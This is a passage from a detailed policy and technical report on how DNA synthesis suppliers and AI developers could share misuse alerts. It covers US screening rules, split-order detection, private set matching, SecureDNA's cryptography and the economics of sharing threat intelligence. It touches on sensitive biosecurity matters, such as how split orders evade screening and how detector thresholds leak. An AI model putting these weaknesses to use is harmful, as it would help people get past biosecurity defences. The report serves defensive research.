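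This was an alert about a technique, much like a private warning about a jailbreak. Relatively few companies make the software, so the researchers could reach most of those who needed the warning without telling the whole industry.

The repair helped only suppliers that installed it. Publishing a list of those that had not would put pressure on them but also show attackers which suppliers to target. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030, but it also wants published information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A trusted third party could reconcile these aims by giving each supplier its own result privately and publishing only the industry average.

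### The October 2026 standard and its replacement

On 13 October 2026, a stricter definition of a sequence of concern took effect under the US government's 2024 framework. Ram (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, described it as a change from resemblance to function. Suppliers now had to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on applying the new definition before that date, but had issued none by 2 October. It appears to have issued none before the White House replaced the whole framework on 5 November, 23 days after the definition took effect.

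The framework bound suppliers only indirectly. Researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from companies that followed it, according to the health department's page on the framework, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. They had to report illegitimate orders, retain records and protect their data, but none of their six duties involved warning other suppliers.

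The replacement, NSTM-6, also works through federal funding but adds independent checks and penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that also works on biological risks, describes how it will work in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software or services verified by NIST, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with a limited exception for offline use. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against their whole institution.

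The policy will also have verified screeners send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve, and NIST will standardise the timing and procedure. This should address much of the ignorance that *Screening State of Play* found. The FBI could also notice that two suppliers had flagged the same customer. But the reports go only to the government, and NTI mentions no duty to warn other suppliers. If no part of a split order raises a flag, the FBI won't learn of it either.

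The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, until October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as calling the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. He doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but warned that customers could still divide orders among suppliers and that university biosafety officers would have far more to do.

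The man with the payment card probably has no federal grant, so the policy would not apply to his purchase. Many suppliers with both federally funded and private customers will probably choose to screen everyone, because one procedure is simpler than two. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Unless the supplier in the invented case screens voluntarily, it could ship the order without anyone checking it.

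### The split-order mechanism in S. 3741

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741, 2026) would make suppliers contribute to a system that compares their orders. The Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to write rules for companies, including foreign ones, that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to anyone in the United States. The rules would apply whether or not the customer had federal funding. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that such conditions on access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

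Each supplier's screening system would have to allow the "privacy-preserving submission of information" about orders for potential sequences of concern. This information would go to a mechanism for detecting orders split across suppliers, run by the Secretary or by an independent organisation the Secretary designates. If one supplier reported an order for part of a listed sequence and another reported an order for a different part, the mechanism could connect the two orders.

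The bill leaves the most important details to the Secretary, including who would be notified of a match, how quickly, and whether suppliers would have to hold their orders while they waited. Some products ship within a day, so an answer that took a week would often come too late. The mechanism would also cover only orders for "potential" sequences of concern. If the rules defined these narrowly, suppliers might never submit a part that looked harmless, but a very broad definition would have them sending in information about many ordinary customers.

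The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information would, "if applicable", protect customer information in a submission from disclosure. Where it applies, a journalist or rival supplier could not get the names of a company's customers through a records request. The exemption doesn't restrict what the government itself may do with the names, such as passing them to the FBI. The words "if applicable" leave room for argument about whether it covers a private individual whose details are personal rather than commercial.

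Other provisions would help suppliers and honest customers. Universities with a good record could get faster review, and a supplier with an ambiguous result could ask the government for help. The government might know something the supplier doesn't, for example that an agency is already familiar with the laboratory. Companies that broke the screening rules could be fined up to $750,000, and individuals up to $500,000.

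Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor on 29 January 2026, the date given in the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

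### Whether AI developers and suppliers exchange alerts

AI developers and DNA suppliers have no publicly known regular channel for alerts about customers. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues wrote that Sentinel Bio was looking to develop ways to relay signs of misuse to law enforcement. They were increasingly optimistic about combining such signs from different parts of the biological supply chain, but described this as work to be done. As a funder close to the field, Sentinel Bio would probably know of an existing channel, although companies might keep one secret. A developer can still contact a supplier about a particular case, much as Anthropic contacted Apple and Google about the fraudulent dating apps.

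The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the open letter of June 2026 alongside leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The signatories asked lawmakers to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. They did not propose that AI developers tell suppliers anything, so the letter is not evidence that the two groups share threat intelligence. The duties they wanted would fall entirely on companies that sell DNA or the machines to make it.

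The two industries can connect their systems when both gain from it. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks linked the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. Reducing the cost of making a protein gave both an obvious reason to cooperate. Sharing an alert would reduce the privacy of the developer's users and might lose the supplier a sale, while most of the benefit would go to the public.

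### What a link would need

To match a DNA customer with an AI user, the two companies would first need an indicator that both hold. A supplier typically collects a customer's name, institution, address, telephone number and email address. An AI developer may have an email address and a payment card but know nothing about the user's employer. Matching would miss many real connections because many scientists order DNA through a university purchasing office and use AI through a personal account, so the lack of a match would be poor evidence of innocence.

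An AI developer and a DNA supplier would also need to describe the biology in terms that both understand. The developer has a record of a user's conversation about altering a pathogen, while the supplier has an order for a sequence that may come from that pathogen. If the developer's alert names only a broad category such as "virology", the supplier can't tell whether the order is related to the conversation. But a detailed description of the request may spread dangerous information or reveal a scientist's unpublished idea. A biologist at a trusted third party could read both records and tell the supplier only whether they appeared to concern the same work.

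Privacy depends greatly on whether the developer or the supplier sends the first message. The hypothetical detector described earlier flagged 45 malicious users and about 5,000 innocent ones. If the developer sent the whole list to 30 suppliers, they would receive more than 150,000 entries in total, almost all about innocent people, many of whom would never order DNA. If suppliers instead asked developers about a customer only when they couldn't resolve a suspicious order, and this happened 300 times a year, the developers would check 300 customers and nobody would circulate a list.

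In the invented case, the supplier's doubts about the laboratory would be enough reason to ask about the man. The supplier would learn that two AI companies had low-confidence alerts about him, and could hold the order while it asked for better evidence. The weakness of this design is that the supplier would fill an order from a customer it had no doubts about, however alarming his conversations with AI had been. Developers could warn suppliers directly in the few cases that their own investigators rated both severe and well supported.

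DNA suppliers should also share information with AI developers. When a customer orders a sequence of concern and can't explain why, that is often stronger evidence than a question to a chatbot, because the customer has tried to get the material. If the supplier reported the refused order through the exchange, an AI developer could review the customer's chatbot account and perhaps find out what they were trying to do.

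DNA suppliers are only one source of material. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Sentinel Bio's new programme covers contract research companies, automated laboratories and sellers of live pathogens. All of these might eventually have to join in sharing information.

### The objection from legitimate research

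Virologists ask AI models about viruses and order viral DNA as part of their work. If AI developers and DNA suppliers linked their records, honest specialists would therefore match far more often than the general public. The supplier would learn almost nothing from a match for a virologist at a well-known institute, yet her questions to an AI model would have factored into a decision about her DNA order. She might stop asking the model about dangerous procedures, including how to carry them out safely.

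Much of this objection does not apply if suppliers ask AI developers only about unresolved orders. A supplier that has already verified a virologist's institution and purpose has no reason to ask about her. EBRC also suggests that trusted customers could obtain a certificate in advance for certain kinds of sequence. An AI developer that has verified a scientist for access to its biological tools might, with her consent, confirm this to a supplier, so the link could speed up some orders as well as delay others.

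The burden would fall mainly on honest researchers who find it hardest to prove their legitimacy, such as those at new companies, at small institutions or in countries whose universities a reviewer doesn't recognise. Suppliers would ask AI developers about these researchers more often simply because they knew less about them. Requiring consent would not fully protect them, because refusing would look suspicious once most customers allowed the check.

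Suppliers could measure the burden before they acted on any match. They could run old, resolved orders through a trial version of the link, with customers' identities protected, and count how many honest researchers it would have delayed. They could also compare the rates for new and little-known laboratories with those for large universities. If the link delayed hundreds of honest researchers and added no useful evidence about refused orders, the objection would be decisive.

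## Methods for comparing alerts without revealing them

Even a trial link between DNA suppliers and AI developers would need a way to compare customer lists without handing them over. Several methods can do this, and they differ in what each participant still learns, how much computing they need and whether anyone uses them in practice yet.

### Removing names, and why hashing is not enough

An alert can identify an ordinary customer, as well as a scientist in a small field, even after the name is deleted. Suppose an AI service has 50 million users, and an alert describes a customer who lives in a certain city, asked about virology and opened the account on a certain day. If one user in 100 lives in that city, one in 1,000 asks about virology and one in 300 joined on that day, and these facts are unrelated, the description fits fewer than two people on average.

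Members can replace the identifier in an alert with a hash, a fixed-length code that a public formula computes from the identifier. The formula is impractical to reverse, but it always gives the same hash for the same email address, so two companies can still match alerts by comparing hashes instead of addresses.

Hashes are hard to reverse, but anyone can hash a list of guessed email addresses. Ten thousand first names and 100,000 surnames make a billion pairs. Writing each pair in ten common formats, such as with a dot or an initial, and adding ten popular email providers gives 100 billion likely addresses. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second with a standard function such as SHA-256, so it would finish the list in under two minutes. Any hash in the exchange that matches one from the list reveals the address behind it.

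Hashing would not protect the card number in the specimen alert any better. A typical card number has sixteen digits. At least the first six identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. That leaves at most nine unknown digits, or a billion possibilities for each issuer.

Members could mix a secret key into the formula so that outsiders couldn't test their guesses, but every member would have the key and could test guesses about any other member's customers. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with short pieces of DNA. A virus with a genome of 30,000 letters contains only 29,971 overlapping pieces of 30 letters, so a member with the published genome could hash them all in a fraction of a second.

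### Private matching

Private matching avoids this weakness by keeping the key from the members who hold the identifiers. It often uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets two parties compute a keyed code together. One party supplies the input, the other supplies the key, and neither sees the other's contribution.

Let x be the identifier and k the secret key on a server. H is a hash function that turns x into an element of a large mathematical group, in which raising an element to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is infeasible. The exchange has three steps:

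1. The member picks a random number r and sends H(x)^r to the server.
2. The server raises this to the power k and returns H(x)^(rk).
3. The member removes r by raising the reply to the power 1/r, and obtains H(x)^k.

An example with small numbers shows how r cancels out. Suppose every result is the remainder after division by 23, the man's card number hashes to 3, and the key is 5. The first AI company picks r = 4 and sends 12, the remainder of 3⁴. The server returns 18, the remainder of 12⁵. In this group, raising to the power 3 undoes raising to the power 4, so the company computes 18³ and gets 13. This is also the remainder of 3⁵, so the company has the correct code without having seen the key. The second AI company has the same card on file and picks r = 2. It sends 9, receives 8 and also ends up with 13.

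The server's operator saw a 12 and a 9 but can't tell that they came from the same card. Real systems use groups so large that nobody can find r or k by trial and error.

Suppose two AI developers have each flagged five accounts, and one person is on both lists. Each developer sends five disguised identifiers to the key server and recovers five codes. Both send their codes to a separate matching service, which finds one code on both lists and tells each developer which of its entries matched, so each can look up the account.

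| Participant | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | One of its five accounts is on B's list, and the other four are not | B's other four accounts |
| Developer B | One of its five accounts is on A's list, and the other four are not | A's other four accounts |
| Operator of the key server | Each developer asked for five codes | The identifiers, the codes and whether anything matched |
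| Operator of the matching service | Each list has five entries, and one entry is on both | Whom any of the entries describe |

The two operators have to be independent. If they colluded, they could compute codes for the 100 billion likely addresses and look for them among the developers' codes, just as an attacker can with ordinary hashing.

A dishonest developer could try something similar by asking the key server about one likely address after another, so the server has to limit queries. At 1,000 queries a day, checking the whole list would take more than 270,000 years. The limit would hardly affect honest members. In the earlier example, DNA suppliers needed to ask about only 300 unresolved orders a year.

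The limit does little to protect any particular person, though. A developer that wants to know whether a rival has flagged a scientist can add her address to its own list and see whether the address matches. Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025) note in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* that private matching remains vulnerable to such substituted inputs, even in versions designed to withstand members who break the rules.

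### Opening a record only after several flags

In the two-developer example, two flags were enough to reveal a match, but threshold matching lets members require three or more. Arpaci and colleagues built their version on Shamir's secret sharing, a 1979 method that splits a secret into pieces. Anyone with a set number of pieces can recover the secret, while fewer pieces reveal nothing about it.

Say that three members must flag a card before anybody learns of it. Each member's software uses a key that the members share to turn the card number into a curve, such as y = 2x + x². All the curves are of this type, so they all pass through zero when x is zero. Member 1 sends a central collector the height of its curve at x = 1, which is 3. Member 2 sends the height at x = 2, which is 8, and member 3 sends the height at x = 3, which is 15. The collector knows neither the card nor the curve, but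 it can calculate where a curve through those three points would be at x = 0:

(3 × 3) − (3 × 8) + 15 = 0

The zero means all three members flagged the same card. If member 3 had flagged a different card and sent 20, the answer would have been 5. The collector learns nothing from only two points, because a curve of this type can pass through zero and any two other points.

The collector still has to work out which points to try together, and testing every combination would take far too long. Members therefore use hashing to put their points into numbered slots, so that points for the same card usually land in the same slot. They fill the empty slots with random numbers. Two cards are sometimes assigned to the same slot, so a single table can miss a match up to 37% of the time. Arpaci and colleagues use 20 tables with different arrangements, which reduces the chance of a miss to less than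 one in a trillion.

Researchers tested the method on a week of real network logs from 54 Canadian institutions, looking for outside internet addresses that had contacted at least three of them within the same hour, which can indicate a coordinated attack. An average of 33 institutions took part in each hourly run, and the longest list in a run averaged about 144,000 addresses. The collector needed 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at worst, on a server with 80 processor cores. The previous best method would have taken days. In earlier research, the detection rule had caught 95% of attacks on several institutions, but that figure doesn't measure how many innocent addresses the rule also flagged.

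The private version is a prototype. The Canadian programme that supplied the logs already uses the detection rule, but participating institutions still send it their logs in readable form.

The amount of computation grows quickly with membership because the collector has to try every group of three members. There are 5,456 such groups among 33 members and 280,840 among 120, roughly the size of the Open Secure AI Alliance in August 2026. At the speed of the Canadian test, the calculation for 120 members with lists of 144,000 entries would take almost two and a half hours. AI developers would probably have much shorter lists. With 5,000 entries each, about the number of people the hypothetical detector flagged, it would take around five minutes.

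A threshold of three would protect a student who asked one company a clumsy question. It would also keep the record on the man with the payment card closed until the DNA supplier flagged his order, whereas a threshold of two would have linked the AI companies' reports days earlier. A threshold also counts flags without weighing them. Three overlapping flags on an honest virologist would open her record, while a single report of a serious, well-investigated threat would stay closed, so an exchange would need another way to share it.

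### How SecureDNA screens orders

SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, uses related cryptography in daily operation. It compares DNA orders with a list of hazards rather than matching alerts, but it has to protect both sides in much the same way. A customer's order may be a trade secret, and the full hazard list would help people evade the screening. The software was still free in April 2026, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

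A supplier's software cuts each order into short overlapping windows and disguises them with a random number. Key servers apply the secret key. The supplier's software then removes the random number and sends the resulting codes to a database of hazard codes. The database reports any matches and returns a signed, dated record of the check, which the supplier can later show to a regulator.

SecureDNA divides the key among five servers by Shamir's method. Any three can do the work, and an intruder who controls two learns nothing about the key. An earlier preprint with the same title, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), sets out the algebra. Each of the three servers raises the disguised window to the power λk, where k is now that server's share of the key and λ is a known number that depends on which servers are answering. Multiplying the replies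 adds the exponents:

H(x)^(rλ₁k₁) × H(x)^(rλ₂k₂) × H(x)^(rλ₃k₃) = H(x)^(rK)

K is the full key, which no single machine ever has to hold. The supplier's software removes r as before. SecureDNA changes the key every one to two weeks, so an intruder would have to take over three servers within that time.

The database's operator learns an order's length and perhaps whether it shares any windows with other orders. If something in the order matches, the operator also learns which listed hazard it matched.

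A system with sound cryptography can still be insecure. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in how SecureDNA's components verified one another's identity. The weakness could have undermined the system's query limits, and version 1.1.0 fixed it.

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made, about 67 million DNA letters in total. The system would have refused 0.27% of these sequences. Thirty of the refusals, or 7%, were false alarms, which is about one for every 5,000 sequences screened. It missed none of the controlled sequences in the test. In a speed demonstration, it screened 40 million letters in under ten minutes, and the computing cost the customer 61 cents.

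These are strong results, but SecureDNA's developers produced them. They had also removed from the hazard list any window that appears in a known harmless sequence, so the system could hardly flag those sequences by mistake. All thirty false alarms came from sequences missing from the public database the developers used. The test also counted a refusal as correct if the sequence was controlled, even though the orders were real and nearly all the customers were presumably honest researchers. SecureDNA lets such customers order a controlled sequence if their institution's biosafety officer has signed a digital exemption for it.

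### Matching the parts of a split order

Private matching finds identical entries, but the parts of a split order differ from one another, so two suppliers could compare everything they had sold and find no matches. S. 3741, a U.S. Senate bill, would require a private way to detect split orders, and matching lists would not be enough to meet that requirement.

Suppliers first need a common reference that shows how the parts of a hazard fit together. SecureDNA stores the codes for each hazard in their original order and can log which ones have appeared in orders. If one supplier's order matches the beginning of a hazard and another's matches the middle, the log links the two orders. SecureDNA could then notify the suppliers or the police, and suppliers could hold any order for the remaining parts until the customer proved they were authorised to have them.

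The log records which supplier sent each match but not which customer placed the order, so no one can tell from the log alone whether the matches came from the twenty vaccine laboratories in the earlier example or from one customer splitting an order. Baum and colleagues would use statistical patterns over time to decide when to look more closely. This is good for privacy, but it might produce many false alarms about widely studied viruses. Excluding orders with a valid exemption would remove some of them. Suppliers could also attach a private code for the customer's card or delivery address, so that the system could check whether several parts of one hazard were going to the same place.

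Customer codes would be hard to match because parts may arrive weeks apart, SecureDNA changes its key every week or two, and the same card produces different codes under different keys. The 2024 version of *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a way to convert the stored hazard codes to a new key without exposing them, and a similar procedure might work for customer codes.

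Matching also depends on how many suppliers take part. If half took part and a customer split an order between two suppliers chosen at random, both would be in the system only 25% of the time. With 80% taking part, it would be 64%. A model in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, gave a similar result for screening in general. In the model, patchy screening achieved almost nothing, and the benefit rose rapidly once coverage passed 50 to 60%.

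Baum and colleagues say that SecureDNA, which is already deployed, can detect split orders if most suppliers adopt it. Their published tests measured only ordinary screening, and nobody has yet shown that split-order detection works across the industry.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's protocol encourages members to notify one another of problematic orders and customers, but *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that they rarely do. Reluctance to share customer information may be one reason. The article suggests using homomorphic encryption to compare orders while they remain encrypted, and pseudo-alignment to quickly find which known sequences a fragment could belong to without lining it up letter by letter.

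If prevention failed, the codes could still help investigators. Suppliers could keep the codes of past orders, and several trusted authorities could each hold part of the old keys. After a catastrophe, the authorities could combine their parts and search the records for the responsible agent.

### Training a shared detector

Matching requires two records of the same person or hazard, so it won't help a company recognise a new customer who behaves like one that another company has banned. Federated learning could help by letting members train one misuse detector together while sending each other updates to the model instead of their users' conversations.

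A coordinator sends every member the current detector. Each member trains it on conversations that its own reviewers have marked as malicious or innocent, and returns the new parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its scores. The coordinator averages them and gives more weight to members with more examples:

new w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

In this formula for three members, w is the value that a member returns for one parameter and n is the number of examples it trained on. If the members have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples and return 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20, the new value is 0.56. The coordinator repeats this for every parameter, sends out the improved detector and starts another round.

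Although the conversations never leave the company, the updates can leak them. A simple detector might have one parameter for each word. If a member trains it on a single conversation, only the parameters for the words in that conversation change, so the coordinator can tell which words it contained. Training on many conversations at once makes this harder, but researchers have reconstructed images and text from updates to much larger models.

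Secure aggregation hides individual updates by having members add random numbers that cancel out in the total. For instance, if member 1 adds 7 to its value and member 2 subtracts 7 from its own, the coordinator gets the correct sum without learning either member's original value.

Even the sum can identify someone, for example if only one user in the whole exchange asked about a rare virus. Differential privacy limits this risk. A calculation is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's data barely changes the probability of each possible result. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. The probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. To achieve this, members cap each person's influence on the result and add random noise.

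The noise reduces accuracy, especially for rare events. If members set ε to 0.1 and counted the users who had tried a certain method, the usual noise would shift the answer by 10 on average. That shift hardly matters when the true count is 1,000, but a true count of 12 could easily come out as 2 or 22. Training has the same problem, because noise that hides one innocent person's conversation also hides much of what the detector could have learned from one malicious conversation. A detector for common fraud could still work, but one for attempts at biological attack might become useless because it would have perhaps a handful of real examples to learn from.

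A dishonest member can also corrupt the detector. The smallest of the three members above has a weight of 10%, but by returning −5.4 instead of 0.20 it could pull the average from 0.56 to zero. The coordinator could cap extreme values or use the median, which would be 0.50. However, if only one honest developer has many biologists among its users, its updates will differ from everyone else's, and the median would discard the knowledge that the others lacked. Subtler corruption might stay within the normal range, so members would have to test each new version of the detector on their own reviewed cases before using it.

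The defences also interfere with one another. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator, which makes a corrupt update harder to detect.

### Secure hardware

Members could instead rely on a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor. The chip encrypts the enclave's data in memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program running in the enclave. Members check this statement, send in their encrypted alerts and receive only the results the program releases.

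An enclave can run almost any ordinary program, usually much faster than cryptographic methods could do the same job. It could therefore find links that exact matching would miss, such as two differently spelled names that probably belong to one person. It might even run an AI model to estimate whether a chatbot conversation and a DNA order concern the same work, though someone would have to measure how often the model was wrong.

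In return, members have to trust the chip's manufacturer and accept the risk of flaws. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, sometimes using physical access to the machine, which the host of an exchange would have. *AI Security Priorities* ranks this technology fourth in importance, but as a way to protect AI models, code and data in use. To compare alerts, a cautious exchange could run private matching inside an enclave, so an intruder would have to defeat both.

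### What the methods leave unsolved

None of these methods checks whether an alert is true. If a member lists an innocent customer, by mistake or out of malice, private matching will find that customer as reliably as a guilty one. Because the entries are hidden, there is also no analyst who could notice that one looks odd. Members could sign their entries and keep the supporting evidence so that an auditor could check a sample.

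Exact matching fails when identifiers differ slightly. An email provider may deliver "j.smith" and "jsmith" to the same mailbox, but their codes have nothing in common. Members can agree to convert identifiers to a standard form first, such as by using lower-case letters and adding country codes to telephone numbers. They could also list likely variants of each identifier, much as SecureDNA adds predicted variants of hazardous sequences. But a ten-letter name has 250 variants that differ by one letter, and some of those will be other people's names.

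When customers adopt new identities, as the operators of the covert platform for virologists did, there may be nothing to match. A shared detector might recognise a returning customer by their behaviour, but it would also flag honest virologists.

Finally, a company that finds a match learns only that somebody else was worried about the same customer. Arpaci and colleagues expect institutions that find a match to share the suspicious address through an ordinary threat-sharing platform, so that everyone can judge how serious it is and take precautions. A DNA supplier deciding whether to hold an order would also need to know the reasons for the suspicion.

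If the man's card matched, the AI developers could disclose their information in stages. The supplier would first learn that two of them had flagged him, then how severe and how certain they thought the threat was, and then read a summary of what he had asked. The developers would hand over the conversations only in a serious case and where the law allowed it. With each stage the supplier could make a better decision, but it would also learn more about a man who may be a microbiology student and about how the developers' safeguards work.

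## What a company risks by sharing, and why it may hold back

If the AI developers told the DNA supplier more about the man with the payment card, the supplier would also learn more about the developers. A company may keep quiet even when it believes an alert would help, because it takes the risk of sending the alert while others get most of the benefit.

### What an alert can disclose

| What an alert can disclose | Who could exploit it | Whether removing names helps |
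|---|---|---|
| How a safeguard works and where it fails | Attackers, and rivals that want to copy a good safeguard | Very little, because the flaw is the same whoever reports it |
| A detector's threshold | Users who want to stay just below it | Only if nobody can tell whose detector it is |
| Customer numbers | Rivals and investors | Yes, unless the figures are large enough to identify the company |
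| A customer's unpublished research or DNA design | Competing laboratories | Only partly, because the idea or sequence is itself the secret |
| An embarrassing incident | Rivals' sales teams, journalists and people who want to sue | Yes, if many companies could have sent the alert |

A company can reveal sensitive information without noticing. If it attaches its detector's score to every alert and the score is never below 80, recipients can guess the threshold. If it reports that a jailbreak turned up in 40 business accounts, or 0.02% of the total, they can work out that it has 200,000 business accounts. A DNA supplier that deletes a start-up's name but includes the sequence it ordered may still reveal the start-up's main product. The supplier could instead name the hazard that the sequence resembled.

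Anonymity is weak in a small group. When a member of the Frontier Model Forum receives an unsigned alert, it can rule itself out, so it has a one-in-five chance of guessing the sender before reading it. A description of the model's features may then reveal which company sent the alert.

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) cites two studies which found that companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. Those announcements were public, so a company that sends a confidential alert risks the same loss only if the alert leaks.

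A recipient can also gain commercially without breaking any rule. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that advanced methods for aligning a model are both safeguards and capabilities. They propose giving commercially sensitive details of a model's development only to governments, while sharing information about risks and safeguards with other developers as well. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap and are hard to separate.

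### A two-company example

Suppose two AI companies each find one jailbreak a month. A company that shares its jailbreak loses 1, in staff time and risk, and the other company gains 3. The table lists company A's result first and company B's second.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A loses 1 by sharing and nothing by withholding. A does better by withholding whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would get 2 if both shared. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Naghizadeh and Liu use it to model members of an ISAC.

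Repeated dealing can change the result, because a company that withholds today may lose tomorrow's alerts. Suppose each company stops sharing for good if it catches the other withholding. Let d be the weight that a company gives to next month's gains compared with this month's. Sharing every month is then worth

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − d)

Withholding brings 3 once and nothing afterwards, so sharing is at least as good if d is 1/3 or more. This assumes that each company always notices when the other withholds. If the chance of noticing is p, d must be at least 1 ÷ (1 + 2p), which is 5/6 when companies notice only one time in ten.

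Honest companies will sometimes come under suspicion too, for instance when an outsider finds a flaw the company missed. If each company has a 5% chance of this in any month, two companies that stop sharing at the first suspicion will share for about ten months on average.

Naghizadeh and Liu prove that firms that are patient enough can still come close to full sharing, provided they have either an outside monitor that publishes imperfect ratings of each firm's candour or a platform for comparing their suspicions. In their worked example, when the monitor suspects only one of two firms, that firm's future gains fall and the other's rise. An exchange could do this by making the suspected company contribute for a few months before it received anything.

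This works better for jailbreaks, which developers find all the time, than for attempted biological attacks. A company that discounts future gains by 5% a month weights an alert two years away at only 0.29, below the one-third required. Companies could address this by covering all alerts under one arrangement, so that a company caught hiding a biological threat would also lose the next month's jailbreak alerts.

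Kolt and colleagues propose instead that only developers that contribute information should receive any from others. In the example, a company that withheld would get 0 instead of 3, so it would do better to share. However, it could lose almost nothing by submitting an old jailbreak that everyone knows and still collect alerts worth 3, so members would have to judge the quality of contributions. The rule would also exclude small developers with nothing to report, even though a user refused elsewhere may turn to them next. An exchange could make an exception for urgent warnings, but it would then have less to withhold from companies that contribute nothing.

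A law could instead require companies to share. If regulators discovered one in ten withheld alerts, the fine would have to be more than ten times what a company loses by sharing. Even when facing a heavy fine, a company may send only a vague alert that nobody can use. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality* (2023) models two competing insurers that must share data on cyber risk, and raises concerns about making such sharing mandatory. Legal requirements work better when the event is easy to define. Naghizadeh and Liu cite research that found less identity theft after laws required companies to disclose breaches, but a stolen customer file is much easier to define than a suspicious conversation about a virus.

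### What the economic models assume

Economists studied this problem when ISACs were new. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that firms may refuse to share even when sharing costs them nothing directly. In the simplest version of its model, a firm's spending on security also protects its partner to the extent that the firm shares what it learns. Suppose two firms would each spend 12 alone, and an exchange makes each pass on half the value of its spending to the other. Each then spends 8 and gets the equivalent of 4 from the other, so both have as much protection as before at two-thirds of the cost.

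If one firm stops sharing, its partner has to spend 12 again. The first firm still receives half the value of that spending, so it can cut its own to 6. When firms are free to choose how much to share, the model's only equilibrium is no sharing. To fix this, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' actual losses, minus the losses expected if everyone shared and spent the right amount.

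In the model, enforced sharing lowers total costs, but firms may cut their own spending so far that their security gets worse. An AI developer might likewise search less for jailbreaks in its own models because five other companies were also looking. If all six did this, they would soon have fewer jailbreaks to share.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers' reactions. In their model, leaks drive customers away, but customers also have more confidence in firms that cooperate on security. Without that added confidence, the firms would share nothing. Firms share more when they are larger and when their products are close substitutes, partly because sharing reduces the pressure to cut prices.

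The leading AI developers are large and sell fairly similar products, which favours sharing in this model. But customers can reward only the cooperation they know about, and the Forum keeps its exchanges confidential and publishes no figures. A DNA supplier that screens strictly may even lose customers to faster rivals.

Gordon and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that no firm profits from another's breach. That assumption fits AI developers poorly, since a customer who loses confidence in one developer's model can switch to another developer's. Developers share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would bring restrictions on all of them, although in June 2026 the government suspended only Anthropic's models.

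The models assume that a firm responds to its own losses. This is where they fit biological risk worst, because the victims of an attack would mostly be outsiders. In one of the formulas used by Gordon and colleagues, a firm that receives no shared information and spends x on security has a 1 ÷ (x + 1) chance of a breach. If a breach would cost the firm L, it does best to spend √L − 1. A firm that would lose 100 therefore spends 9 and accepts a 10% risk. If the total loss to everyone were 10,000, the right amount would be 99, which would reduce the risk to 1%.

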